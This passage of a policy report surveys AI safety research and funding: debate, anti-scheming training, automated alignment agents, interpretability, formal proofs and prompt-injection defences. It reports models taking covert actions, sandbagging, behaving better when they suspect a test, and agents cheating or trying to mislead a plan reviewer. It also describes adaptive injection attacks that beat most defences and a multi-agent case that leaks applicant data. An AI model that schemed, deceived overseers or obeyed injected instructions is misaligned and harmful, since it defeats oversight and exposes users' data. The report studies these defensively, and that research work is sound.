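| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate clearly helped people, but they still chose the wrong answer more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. That accuracy is a weak basis for a theory that requires the final human judgement to be right. Pooling the votes of several judges worked better. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this difference was not statistically significant. For model judges, accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others, and the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance.

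Elasky and colleagues found a possible reason for the mixed results with model judges. One model solved a programming problem or logic puzzle, a second model (the critic) agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points compared with consultancy for three of five combinations of models, and made no measurable difference for the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

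In the three successful combinations, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. This matters because accepting a wrong answer during training rewards the mistake. Further rounds of argument did not improve the results, so a single criticism may be enough and would take less computation. However, five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and computers can check the answers to all of these problems, whereas debate is meant for problems where they can't.

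Neither experiment trained the debaters, and the method's value depends on whether it works in training. Carro and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 that did train them. One found that debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task. In the other, training improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Public funders could usefully pay for more such experiments, particularly with human judges, who are expensive and whom developers have a commercial reason to replace with models.

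### Training models not to scheme

Debate is meant to expose mistakes, but a model might also conceal what it is doing. Researchers call it scheming when a model secretly pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. Scheming is hard to train away because a model that passes a test after training may have stopped scheming or may have learned to hide it better.

Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes an attempt to tell the two apart. Apollo, which evaluates AI models, worked with OpenAI to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. For example, a model might do badly on a test on purpose because it has read that a high score would stop its release.

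The teams gave the models a short set of written rules and trained them to reason about the rules before acting. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the rules forbid covert actions and require the model to refuse and alert a person if it can't comply. The training covered a narrow range of situations. The teams then ran 26 evaluations in more than 180 settings. Other researchers had built these separately so that the models couldn't succeed by repeating what they had practised.

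| | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took covert actions | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Wrote about being tested | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions became about 30 times rarer, but the models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. When the researchers edited o3's written reasoning, covert actions increased if they removed remarks about being tested and decreased if they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models behaving well because they think they are being tested.

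If both rows of the table cover the same tests, and every additional response that mentioned a test would otherwise have been covert, awareness of being tested could explain about 2 of the 12.6 percentage points by which o3's rate of covert responses fell. For o4-mini, it could explain up to 4.6 of 8.4 points, more than half. These rough estimates count only awareness that the models put in writing, and a model may recognise a test without saying so. Detecting that would take interpretability research.

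Results were less impressive on conversations that resembled ordinary use of ChatGPT, where the rate of deception, such as claiming to have fixed code without fixing it, fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI used a different method here, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those from the artificial tests, but a customer would care more about this result.

In another experiment, the researchers trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage its successor before applying the anti-scheming training. The anti-scheming training largely suppressed the hidden goal, though testers could still find situations where the model acted on it. The researchers didn't teach this model to resist the anti-scheming training, which would have been a harder test. When they later trained a model on ordinary skills such as coding, its rate of covert actions rose only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.8%.

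Models' awareness of being tested may be a growing problem. In a separate OpenAI training run that aimed only at better capabilities, the share of responses that mentioned being tested rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. o3 and o4-mini are old by late-2026 standards, so their low rates after training are weak evidence about current models.

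Outsiders couldn't have done this study alone, because OpenAI did most of the training and gave Apollo temporary access to reasoning that it hides from customers.

### AI agents that do alignment research

AI agents can search for fixes to alignment failures themselves if scoring a proposed fix is quick and automatic. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published in August 2026. They did the work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

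The researchers chose ten faults, including deception, flattery, obeying prompt injections and revealing private information. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five public tests. The agents shared their results and tried again. They never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one further test for each fault completely hidden from them.

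The leading method for each of the ten faults beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The methods the researchers selected also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 safety researchers with relevant publications each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, and the agents' best method for each of the seven beat the best human idea. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

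The comparison favored the agents, which could learn from each result, while the human researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it performed. The agents' score is also the best of about 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy measurements is usually partly luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct contest. The agents did no better when given a human idea to start from than when they chose their own, which is more telling.

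The methods also made the models worse at following instructions, which the headline result doesn't show. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of them, including prompt injection and privacy. The methods still passed the check for lost abilities because the test was too small to confirm a fall of less than roughly 11 to 13 points. A benefits office, for example, might not want an assistant that is better at resisting hidden instructions but follows the manager's instructions less often.

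Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the methods the study reported came from these 39 attempts. The agents didn't try hard to avoid detection, but more capable ones might.

A smaller experiment more closely resembled real model development. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt used only about 2,400 examples, and the resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. However, Sonnet 5 was working to improve the model's score on that same audit, so the 65% may overstate how well the model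 would behave elsewhere.

### What this means for grants

Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid the human researchers. The difference per problem is smaller. Five agents working on one problem for 48 hours cost up to $960, plus the cost of the chips. The human researchers' thirty ideas, at eight hours each, cost up to $36,000, or about $5,100 for each of the seven faults. That is still a large saving, and it raises the question of what public grants should pay people to do.

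Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, announced that two of its researchers would each receive $165,000 from the Alignment Project for a year's work, along with computing resources. Linglong Kong will test a statistical method for correcting reward hacking, in which models learn to cheat at their tasks. Reward hacking was one of the ten faults the agents worked on, so agents could probably try many variations of such a method quickly. Bei Jiang will look for ways to measure failures so rare that ordinary tests miss them. Agents of this kind can't do that work yet because they need a test that already exists.

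A funder could therefore try automated researchers on a problem for a week before paying a team to work on it for a year. At the study's rates, a week with five agents would cost about $3,400, plus the cost of chips. If the agents did well, the grant could pay people to check the result and look for side effects. If there was no good test for the agents to use, the money might be best spent on building one. Theoretical work such as the prover-estimator debate would still need people, since no automatic score measures whether an agent is working on the right question.

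On present evidence, sharply cutting grants for human researchers would be a mistake. The study covered faults that researchers already knew how to measure, and Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to open-ended research. Agents also produce more work than people can review, so the shortage shifts from people who propose methods to people who can judge them, a skill usually learned by doing research. Grant money spent on agents goes to the same companies whose models the research is meant to examine, which gives funders a reason to support open models as well.

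### Scientist AI

The methods above all try to make goal-seeking systems safer, but LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, wants to build a system without goals. Yoshua Bengio, chair of the *International AI Safety Report*, founded LawZero in June 2025. According to Hemmadi (2025), in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*, its design, Scientist AI, would have neither goals nor memory. It would estimate how likely statements about the world are to be true, but take no actions of its own.

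One intended use of Scientist AI is to check other models' actions. In the benefits office, the ordinary assistant might try to send ten claimants' files to an outside address. Scientist AI would estimate the probability that this would cause harm, and software would block the transfer if the probability was too high. The assistant could still have the wrong goal but would have less opportunity to act on it.

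This would help only if the estimates were accurate, including for situations unlike any in the training data. LawZero would also have to show that training a very capable predictor doesn't produce hidden goals, which is as difficult to test for as scheming. And an office that attached the predictor to tools and let it choose actions would turn it into an agent. The design is still reasonable for governments to fund, because companies earn money from systems that act and would find one that only estimates probabilities less attractive to sell.

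LawZero's known funding so far is mostly philanthropic. It had raised more than $35 million by August 2025, when the Gates Foundation added a grant. In February 2026, Canada's AI minister said the federal government had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer", according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*. The letter isn't a grant, and LawZero couldn't yet say how much it was asking for.

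## Alignment: inspecting models and proving limits on their behaviour

Testing a model's behaviour is a poor way to find rare failures. If an assistant does something dangerous in one case in a million, 10,000 random tests have only about a 1% chance of including it. Testers would need about three million tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a million. Even that would be weak evidence about a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Governments therefore also fund interpretability research, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings, and formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system's behaviour stays within set limits.

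### Breaking a model's activity into features

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A fairly small model might produce 4,096 numbers per layer for every word or part of a word. These numbers are hard to interpret directly because a single number usually responds to many unrelated things, and the model represents most concepts with many numbers.

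A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller neural network that researchers train to rewrite each list as a sum of a few parts, called features:

x ≈ x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the list of activations and x̂ is the rebuilt version. Each d is a feature's pattern, a list as long as x, and each f is that feature's strength, which is zero or more. The constant b is the same for every input. The autoencoder may have tens of thousands of features to choose from, but for any one word nearly all the strengths should be zero. Training adjusts the patterns and the rule for choosing strengths to minimise a loss:

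loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original list and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy the list almost perfectly by using thousands of features at once, even if none of them meant anything. Researchers also fix the length of the patterns, since the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by making the patterns longer and the strengths smaller.

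The penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate strong features and miss faint ones. Suppose the activations contain one feature with a pattern of length 1 and a true strength of a. The loss for an estimated strength of f is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is less than λ/2. With λ = 1, the autoencoder estimates a true strength of 5 as 4.5 and misses a strength of 0.4. Some newer designs keep only a fixed number of the strongest features, which avoids the underestimation but still drops the faint ones.

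An autoencoder can also easily miss rare features. Ignoring the penalty, leaving out a feature of strength 5 that appears in one passage per million adds 25 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.000025, to the average error. Leaving out a feature of strength 1 that appears in one passage per hundred adds 0.01, which is 400 times as much. If the autoencoder has a limited number of features, it will learn the common one first, even if the rare one triggers a dangerous action.

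### Testing whether a feature causes a behaviour

Researchers usually name a feature by reading the passages in which it is strongest. Suppose one feature in the benefits assistant is strong whenever a claim lacks a tenancy document. That doesn't show that the feature causes the assistant to reject those claims, because the assistant might represent the missing document but base its decision on something else.

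To find out, researchers subtract the feature's contribution, f × d, from the activations, then run the model's remaining layers without other changes. If the assistant rejects 90% of incomplete claims normally and 10% with the feature removed, the feature is probably part of the cause. For comparison, they should also subtract a random pattern of the same size, since any large enough change can disrupt a model. If removing the feature changes nothing, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have another way to reach the same decision.

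The same kind of test works on individual neurons, the simplest units in the network. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the prompt "The truth is the" and set three neurons in one layer to 10. The model then continued with "lie" instead of "truth". They used this example to demonstrate their software, and one prompt isn't enough to show what the neurons do in general.

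### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

In July 2026 Anthropic published a more ambitious study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026) looked for the concepts that Claude is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. They used a tool called the Jacobian lens, which measures the average causal effect of the model's activations on its eventual output across many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026).

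A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes relative to a small change in each input. If raising one activation by 0.1 raises the model's score for the word "France" by 0.3, the entry for that pair is 3. The effect may differ in another sentence, so the researchers average it over many. They can then look for activity that would generally push the model towards saying "France", even while it is writing about something else. They call the set of representations found this way the J-space.

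The experiments also tested whether the J-space affects Claude's reasoning. *A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, a summary of the findings, reports that once "France" is active in the J-space, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers stopped Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its higher-order cognitive functions. This is strong evidence that the J-space matters for deliberate reasoning.

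The J-space accounts for only a few percent of the variance in Claude's activations, according to the technology vendor Apolo, and Claude can speak fluently and recall simple facts without it. A monitor that read the J-space might catch an assistant that was deliberately planning to hide something, but it could easily miss one that rejected incomplete claims out of habit, since a habit may never enter the J-space. Finding nothing suspicious in the J-space would therefore be poor evidence that a model was safe.

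Outsiders have begun to examine the work. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, locate the J-space in a band of the model's intermediate layers. They corresponded with one of the Anthropic researchers during the study, and some of their questions changed it, so they acted more as reviewers than as independent replicators. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which suggests that the lens works on models other than Claude. Hugging Face also points out that the result doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

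### Access to large models

Anthropic's researchers could do this work because they had Claude's weights, which outsiders don't have. AI Forge funds interpretability research at universities, but researchers there also need a model whose weights they can inspect.

Open-weight models solve only part of the problem. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets about 25%, although better open models were available. They attribute this to the difficulty and cost of running the better models. A model with 530 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 1,060 gigabytes, so a laboratory would need at least 14 high-end chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load it.

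NSF is paying for a shared alternative, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), led by Northeastern University. It keeps large open models loaded on a supercomputer at the University of Illinois for researchers to use remotely. A researcher writes an experiment, such as "set these three neurons to 10 and record the answer", and tries it on a small model on her own computer. Software called NNsight converts the experiment into a list of operations and sends it to NDIF, which inserts them into the large model's computation and returns the results. Many researchers can share one loaded copy, and some experiments take a fraction of a second.

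NSF announced a $9 million grant for the project. By August 2025 it had committed $6.19 million, up from $1.6 million at the start, according to federal award data in HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*. The award runs from May 2024 to April 2028, so NSF could still commit the rest. The grant also covers training, which the project is developing with a network of 63 universities and colleges.

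The service is free, but NDIF's *The Fabric* limits the publicly funded computing to researchers with a US affiliation or collaborator. Anyone worldwide with suitable hardware can use the software. The models include several sizes of Llama 3.1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025). They are far better than the models in most of the surveyed papers, but too old for studying faults that appear only in the newest systems.

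### A proof that a tank won't overheat

Interpretability research may show why a model might fail, but it can't guarantee that the model won't. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, set up the Safeguarded AI programme to pursue such guarantees. Its method combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what must not happen, and a verifier that checks a proof.

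Suppose a neural network controls the heater in a chemical tank that must stay at or below 80 °C. The world model is an equation for the temperature one minute from now:

next T = T + u − 0.05(T − 20) + w

T is the current temperature and u is the heat the controller adds, between 0 and 3 degrees. The tank loses 5% of the difference between its temperature and the 20 °C room. The last term, w, is the change the engineers can't predict, which they assume is at most half a degree either way.

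The specification is that T never exceeds 80. The neural network alone doesn't satisfy it, because continuous full heat could take the tank towards 90 °C. The engineers therefore add a simple backup that turns the heater off above 79 °C. The verifier now has two cases to check:

- At or below 79 °C, the network may choose full heat. The highest possible next temperature is 0.95 × 79 + 1 + 3 + 0.5 = 79.55 °C.
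- Between 79 and 80 °C, the heater is off. The highest possible next temperature is 0.95 × 80 + 1 + 0.5 = 77.5 °C.

Both results are below 80, so a tank that starts at or below the limit stays there, whatever the neural network does. The proof doesn't require anyone to understand or test the network. The quantity 80 − T is a barrier function, a formula that stays at zero or above as long as the system is safe. The proof shows that no allowed step can make it negative.

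For harder systems, finding such a formula can take an enormous search, but checking one takes much less computation. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann proposes leaving the search to AI and keeping the checker small enough to trust. Some certificates limit the probability of reaching a dangerous state instead of ruling it out. Suppose engineers find a risk score that is never negative and that, on average, never rises from one step to the next. If it starts at 1 and every dangerous state scores at least 1,000, the chance of ever reaching a dangerous state is at most 1 in 1,000.

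### How Safeguarded AI changed direction

ARIA backed the programme with £59 million. In early 2024, ARIA planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under such guarantees, and so persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verified its actions. Nine UK teams began work on applications in April 2025, two of them led from Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

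In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a planned competition to develop specialised AI for the programme, shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have the abilities he had planned to fund. He also thought that, more likely than not, no applicant would succeed. ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools, which it will release as open source.

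ARIA then cancelled a second round of funding for applications such as energy and supply chains, and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser and Nora Ammann took over as director. She says another reason for the changes is that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, eight cybersecurity projects now share £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. One aims to contain AI agents and another to protect code on millions of Android devices. The teams work in eight-week sprints so they can raise their targets as AI improves, according to SOTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*.

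ARIA sensibly used its freedom to stop an £18 million competition that had lost its purpose, and few grant programmes could have done it so quickly. The programme now has less to do with alignment, though. A verified sandbox could stop the benefits assistant from sending files to a stranger, which is useful whatever the assistant's goals are, but it wouldn't make the assistant decide claims correctly.

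The programme ends in late 2027, and its results so far are mostly groundwork. One of the earlier teams, which studies pharmaceutical supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of their processes. ARIA hasn't yet shown that AI can verify large, working systems at a reasonable cost. The cybersecurity projects are meant to test whether it can.

### DARPA's CLARA programme

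With *CLARA*, DARPA is trying to build proof into AI systems from the start by closely combining machine learning with automated reasoning, in which a program draws conclusions from explicit rules and can show each step. DARPA argues that the industry's usual method, attaching a reasoning program to a language model, gives weak assurance.

In the benefits office, a neural network might read a claimant's letter and extract the date her tenancy began. Written rules would then determine whether she qualifies, and the system would produce a proof listing the rules and facts it used. A caseworker could follow the proof and correct a single rule without retraining the whole system.

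Reasoning about uncertain facts can require impossible amounts of computation. *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026) gives the example of 600 statements that may each be true or false. Describing how likely every combination is takes 2^600 numbers, more than 10^180. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, 60 × 2^10 = 61,440 numbers are enough. CLARA looks for such structure so that computing time grows manageably with the size of the problem.

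In DARPA's 15-month first phase, a system must combine at least one kind of machine learning with one kind of automated reasoning, prove its answers automatically, and make no more errors than the best existing system. In the nine-month second phase, it must combine at least three kinds of learning and reasoning in total and need less training data than existing systems. Grosof's main evidence that rules can work in practice is his own 2015 pilot on US banking regulation. It was about 1,000 times faster than a largely manual process and raised about a hundredth as many false alarms. The banking rules were already written down, which made the task unusually suitable.

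DARPA limits each award to $2 million, according to its *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). DARPA (2026) planned to make the awards by 16 June and start work on 22 June. CLARA's two years are short for such basic research, and the similar defence project that Ventsias describes lasts five.

### Whether the proofs can be trusted

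The main objection to formal guarantees is that a proof is only as reliable as its world model and specification. If a heatwave warms the room to 40 °C, the tank loses heat more slowly, and full heat could take it from 79 °C to 80.55 °C, above the limit. The proof is still correct for the cooler room it assumed, but it doesn't cover this one. It also assumes that the heater always switches off on command. If the switch had a one-in-a-million chance of jamming each minute, it would have about a 41% chance of jamming at least once in a year.

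The specification can also be inadequate. If the chemical spoils below 60 °C, a controller that never turned the heater on would satisfy the specification and ruin every batch. Engineers can fix this by adding a lower limit, but a similar proof for a benefits office would require a mathematical definition of a fair decision and equations for how decisions affect claimants' lives. Nobody knows how to write either.

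The same objection applies to CLARA. If the neural network misreads the date on a tenancy agreement, the rules will produce a valid proof of the wrong decision. The shortcut for 600 statements also depends on the groups being independent. If a flood can cause both a power cut and a road closure, and the two are in different groups, the system will underestimate the chance of both happening.

Ammann accepts that trust rests on the specifications and assumptions, but she argues that people can then concentrate on checking those, with tools that point out hidden assumptions and unusual cases, instead of reviewing everything an AI produces. She also proposes monitoring a system in use and raising an alarm when events don't fit the model. At 70 °C, for example, the tank's equation allows at most 71 °C a minute later, so a reading of 71.5 °C would show that something was wrong. The alarm has to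 come early, because in the heatwave the tank could go from 79 °C to above the limit in one minute, before a monitor that only compared readings detected anything unusual.

The reply is more convincing for software, because engineers can specify exactly what a program may do. ARIA (2026) says that proofs eliminate entire classes of attack, and claims only that this leaves defenders fewer weaknesses to worry about. In practice, verified components from HACMS, an earlier DARPA programme, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, now runs ARIA, so the agency has both direct experience of the method and a reason to favour it. But the verified components were conventional software, and their success doesn't show that anyone can write an adequate specification for a language model's decisions.

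Using AI to write the proofs creates a further risk if the AI also helps to write the specification. It could make the specification too weak and then produce a valid proof that the system meets it. The checker would accept that proof, so a person would still have to notice what the specification left out, even if, as Dalrymple argues, a proof checker is harder to cheat than an ordinary test because a proof must cover every case and not just the ones in the test. Ammann acknowledges that the value of AI in this work depends on how aligned and reliable the agents are, so the programme still relies partly on progress in the kind of alignment research it was meant to make less necessary.

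## Protection against prompt injection

Developers can make a language model less likely to follow an instruction hidden in an email, but nobody has found a training method that makes it ignore all such instructions. The strongest defences therefore limit what an AI agent can do after it reads text from strangers, so that security doesn't depend on the model ignoring the instruction.

### Why the model can't separate data from instructions

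The benefits assistant receives the office's rules and a claimant's email as one sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word. The office's software can add labels to mark where the email begins and ends, but the labels are tokens too, and the model may not treat them as boundaries.

Databases have a similar weakness, called SQL injection after the language that programs use to query them. Suppose a web form asks for a surname and the website pastes the answer into a database command. An attacker can type part of a command instead of a surname, and the database will carry it out. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the surname separately. The database then treats the input as a value to look up, even if it reads like a command.

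In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that comparing the two is dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix exists. Programmers can keep commands and values apart in a database because it processes them differently. A language model only predicts the next token, so it has no separate place for data such as an email. He thinks developers may never fully fix prompt injection.

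David C describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A deputy here is a program with permissions that the person using it lacks. If an assistant can open case files, a stranger who can't may try to get the assistant to open them. One simple rule he recommends is to reduce the model's permissions to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then draft a reply but couldn't open anyone else's file.

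The comparison with SQL injection is still useful as a warning about timing. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on vulnerable databases. David C fears the same will happen as companies add language models to most of their software.

### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can train a model to give some sources more authority than others. They first rank the sources, for example by putting the developer's rules first, the user's request second, and anything a tool returns, including emails and web pages, last. Next they collect examples in which the sources conflict. In one, a caseworker might ask for a summary of an email that contains an instruction to delete a file. In the preferred response, the model summarises the email and does not delete the file. Developers then train the model to respond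 this way.

This method is attractive because the agent can still use all its tools and the office doesn't have to rebuild anything. But the model has only learned a tendency to follow the ranking. Its training examples cover a tiny share of the emails an attacker could write, and it may apply the ranking wrongly to an email unlike any of them.

Some methods need fewer resources and do not change the model's weights. Spotlighting marks or encodes outside text so that the model can recognise it more easily, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out that these methods also rely on learned behaviour and offer no firm guarantee.

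### Filtering inputs and actions

An office can also put a filter in front of the assistant. A second, usually smaller model reads each email first and scores how likely it is to contain an injected instruction. The office blocks emails that score above a chosen threshold.

A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless emails. Suppose the office receives 10,000 emails a day, ten of which contain an attack, and the filter catches 90% of attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless emails. It would stop nine attacks and about 100 harmless emails from claimants. Staff would have to check about 109 emails to separate them, and one attack would still get through.

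Other filters check the actions an agent attempts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes MELON, which runs the agent once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, to summarise whatever the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, such as sending a file, the instruction probably came from the tool output and not from the user.

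### When attackers adapt

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested MELON and 11 other published defences with adaptive attacks. Two of the 12 mainly address jailbreaks and the rest are relevant to prompt injection. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, often in tests against a fixed list of known attacks.

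The researchers instead proposed attacks, scored the results and used the scores to write better attacks. They automated this loop with several methods and ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

| Defence | Method | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching | Emphasise the difference between the user's request and outside text | Above 95% |
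| StruQ | Trains the model to resist injected instructions | 100% of the cases tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injected instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters text | 71% |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is poor evidence that a defence works.

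The table can't show how often real attacks would succeed. The researchers had plenty of computing power, and in the filter tests their software received the filter's score after each attempt. An attacker emailing a benefits office would get much less feedback. The tests also differed between defences, so the table can't be used to rank them. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful as one layer of protection, because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

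People also remain better attackers than the automated methods. On a selected set of tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

### CaMeL, a design that limits the damage

Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, a public Swiss university, took a different approach in 2025 with CaMeL (short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning"). They assumed that an attacker could fool a model that reads outside text, so they designed the rest of the system to limit the consequences. CaMeL uses two language models and an interpreter, a conventional program that carries out a plan and checks each step (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026).

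Suppose a caseworker types, "Record the move-in date from Ms Reed's latest email and send her a confirmation." The first model, called the privileged model, sees this request and a list of tools, but never sees the email. It writes a plan along these lines:

```
email = latest_email(sender="Ms Reed")
date = extract(email, kind="date")
update_file("Ms Reed", move_in=date)
send(to=address_on_file("Ms Reed"), text=date)
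```

The interpreter then runs the plan. At the second line, it passes the email to the other model, called the quarantined model, which has no tools and must return a date. If the email contains a hidden instruction to send ten claimants' files to a stranger, the quarantined model can't carry it out and the privileged model never reads it. The attacker can still make the quarantined model return the wrong date.

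The interpreter also labels every value with its source and the people allowed to read it. Anything calculated from a value inherits its label, so the date is labelled as coming from Ms Reed's email.

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the office's rules, which are written in ordinary code. These checks matter because an attacker can tamper with the data even when the plan is sound. For example, a caseworker might ask the assistant to send Ms Reed's file to the adviser named in her email, where an attacker has replaced the adviser's address with his own. A rule that each case file can go only to its permitted readers would block the transfer.

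CaMeL in effect provides the separation that David C says the model lacks. The plan works like the database command, and the email only supplies a value for it.

The original design applies its rules only when the plan reaches a tool call, so a forbidden step near the end can waste all the work before it. Nikolaou and colleagues added software that checks the whole plan before it starts. An office could use it to reject any plan that would delete a file before a caseworker approves the deletion. Some of the researchers work for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, a government body.

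### What CaMeL costs in usefulness

The standard test for such designs is AgentDojo, which ETH Zurich researchers built. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a bank and a travel service, and contains 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals. In each attack test, the agent comes across an injected instruction in the data while working on an ordinary task. AgentDojo records whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

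*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces CaMeL's published scores with two models from 2025.

| Model | Bank tasks completed | Workspace | Slack | Travel | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% | 0 of 963 |
| o4-mini-high | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% | 1 of 963 |

CaMeL stopped almost every attack with both models, but the agent's usefulness depended heavily on which model wrote the plans. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing design, tested CaMeL separately. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The SecureClaw team had to adapt CaMeL's code for this comparison and had an interest in the result, so the exact gap is uncertain.

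CaMeL loses usefulness mainly because the privileged model has to commit to a plan before anyone reads the data. A caseworker who opens an email and finds an appeal form can change what she does next, but CaMeL can respond to the form only if its plan already includes a branch for appeals.

The loss in completed tasks seems to be shrinking as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on tasks in managing industrial equipment. It reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. A 13.4-point drop is still large for an office with a queue of claimants.

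This protection has greater drawbacks for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found that plans for these agents needed about 40 branches each, compared with about four in AgentDojo, because the privileged model had to plan for pop-ups, failed clicks and other surprises. Their protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading unprotected agents.

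### Attacks that CaMeL doesn't stop

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one coordinated the work and one sent messages. The user asked the agents to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The coordinator put the summary into its instructions to the messaging agent, which treated the whole text as trusted. An instruction planted in the database then made the messaging agent also email the applicants' details to an outside address.

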